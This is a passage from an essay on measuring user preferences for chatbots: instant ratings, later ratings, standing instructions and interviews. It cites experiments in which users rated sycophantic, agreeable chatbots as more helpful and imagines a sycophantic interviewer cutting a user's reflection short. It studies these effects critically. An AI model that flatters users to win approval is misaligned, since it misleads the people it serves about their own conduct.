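Instant ratings have the best-documented fault. People in Cheng's experiments gave higher marks to advice that made them less willing to apologise. Ratings may still work well for narrower questions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm versions more likeable but no more helpful, and how they compared the versions' helpfulness stayed stable all month. Asking whether an answer helped may therefore remove some of the effect of warmth on ratings. It didn't remove the effect of agreement in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful.

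A later rating gives novelty time to wear off, as the shrinking lead of the warm versions shows, although those were new ratings of the twentieth conversation, not reconsidered ratings of the first. Even after waiting, the man won't know what would have happened if he had apologised. He may blame the silence on his brother's stubbornness and give the advice the top rating. Later ratings should work best where people eventually see the result, as with a recipe or a training plan. They can also be too high if a product's unhappiest users have left before anyone asks them.

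A standing instruction lets him decide while he is calm. Naveed and Fain's experiment provides some evidence that such instructions can work on the model, since telling it to put accuracy first made it much more accurate under pressure. But the researchers wrote that instruction, and the people using the model were less satisfied. Someone who had asked for candour might take it better. The closest evidence may be the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where people kept using limits they had set themselves. But a limit on minutes is easier to follow than "tell me when I'm in the wrong", because the man's judgement of when he is may differ from the chatbot's.

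Interviews seem most likely to capture considered preferences, because they give people time and ask for reasons. The interviews that Klingefjord's group ran led some people beyond their first answers, and Khambatta and colleagues partly achieved this with a single question about ideals. Neither study shows that people stand by their answers months later or live better when a system follows those answers. An interview also takes far longer than a click, so a company could hold one only occasionally and would have to infer what people want in situations it didn't cover.

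The wish for approval could affect all four kinds of answer. It makes the flattering reply pleasant, which raises the instant rating. A month later, the man may have told half the family that he was right, and he would lose face by admitting that the advice was bad. When he writes his standing instruction, he may want to be someone who can take criticism. In an interview, he may give the answer he expects the interviewer to admire. If the interviewer is a sycophantic chatbot, it may praise the first thing he says and cut his reflection short. These are plausible guesses based on what Lim and colleagues say about belonging and status, but none of the experiments tested whether the wish for approval evolved or how much it changes each kind of answer.

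If the guesses are right, the wish makes instant ratings too favourable to flattery but may make interview answers too high-minded, so that they leave out a real need for comfort. A designer can use that difference. When the man gives a thumbs-up to a reply that breaks his own standing instruction, the chatbot could show him both and ask which he wants to keep. His answer would still be only a stated preference, but he would have given it knowing about the conflict, which a thumbs-up alone can't show.
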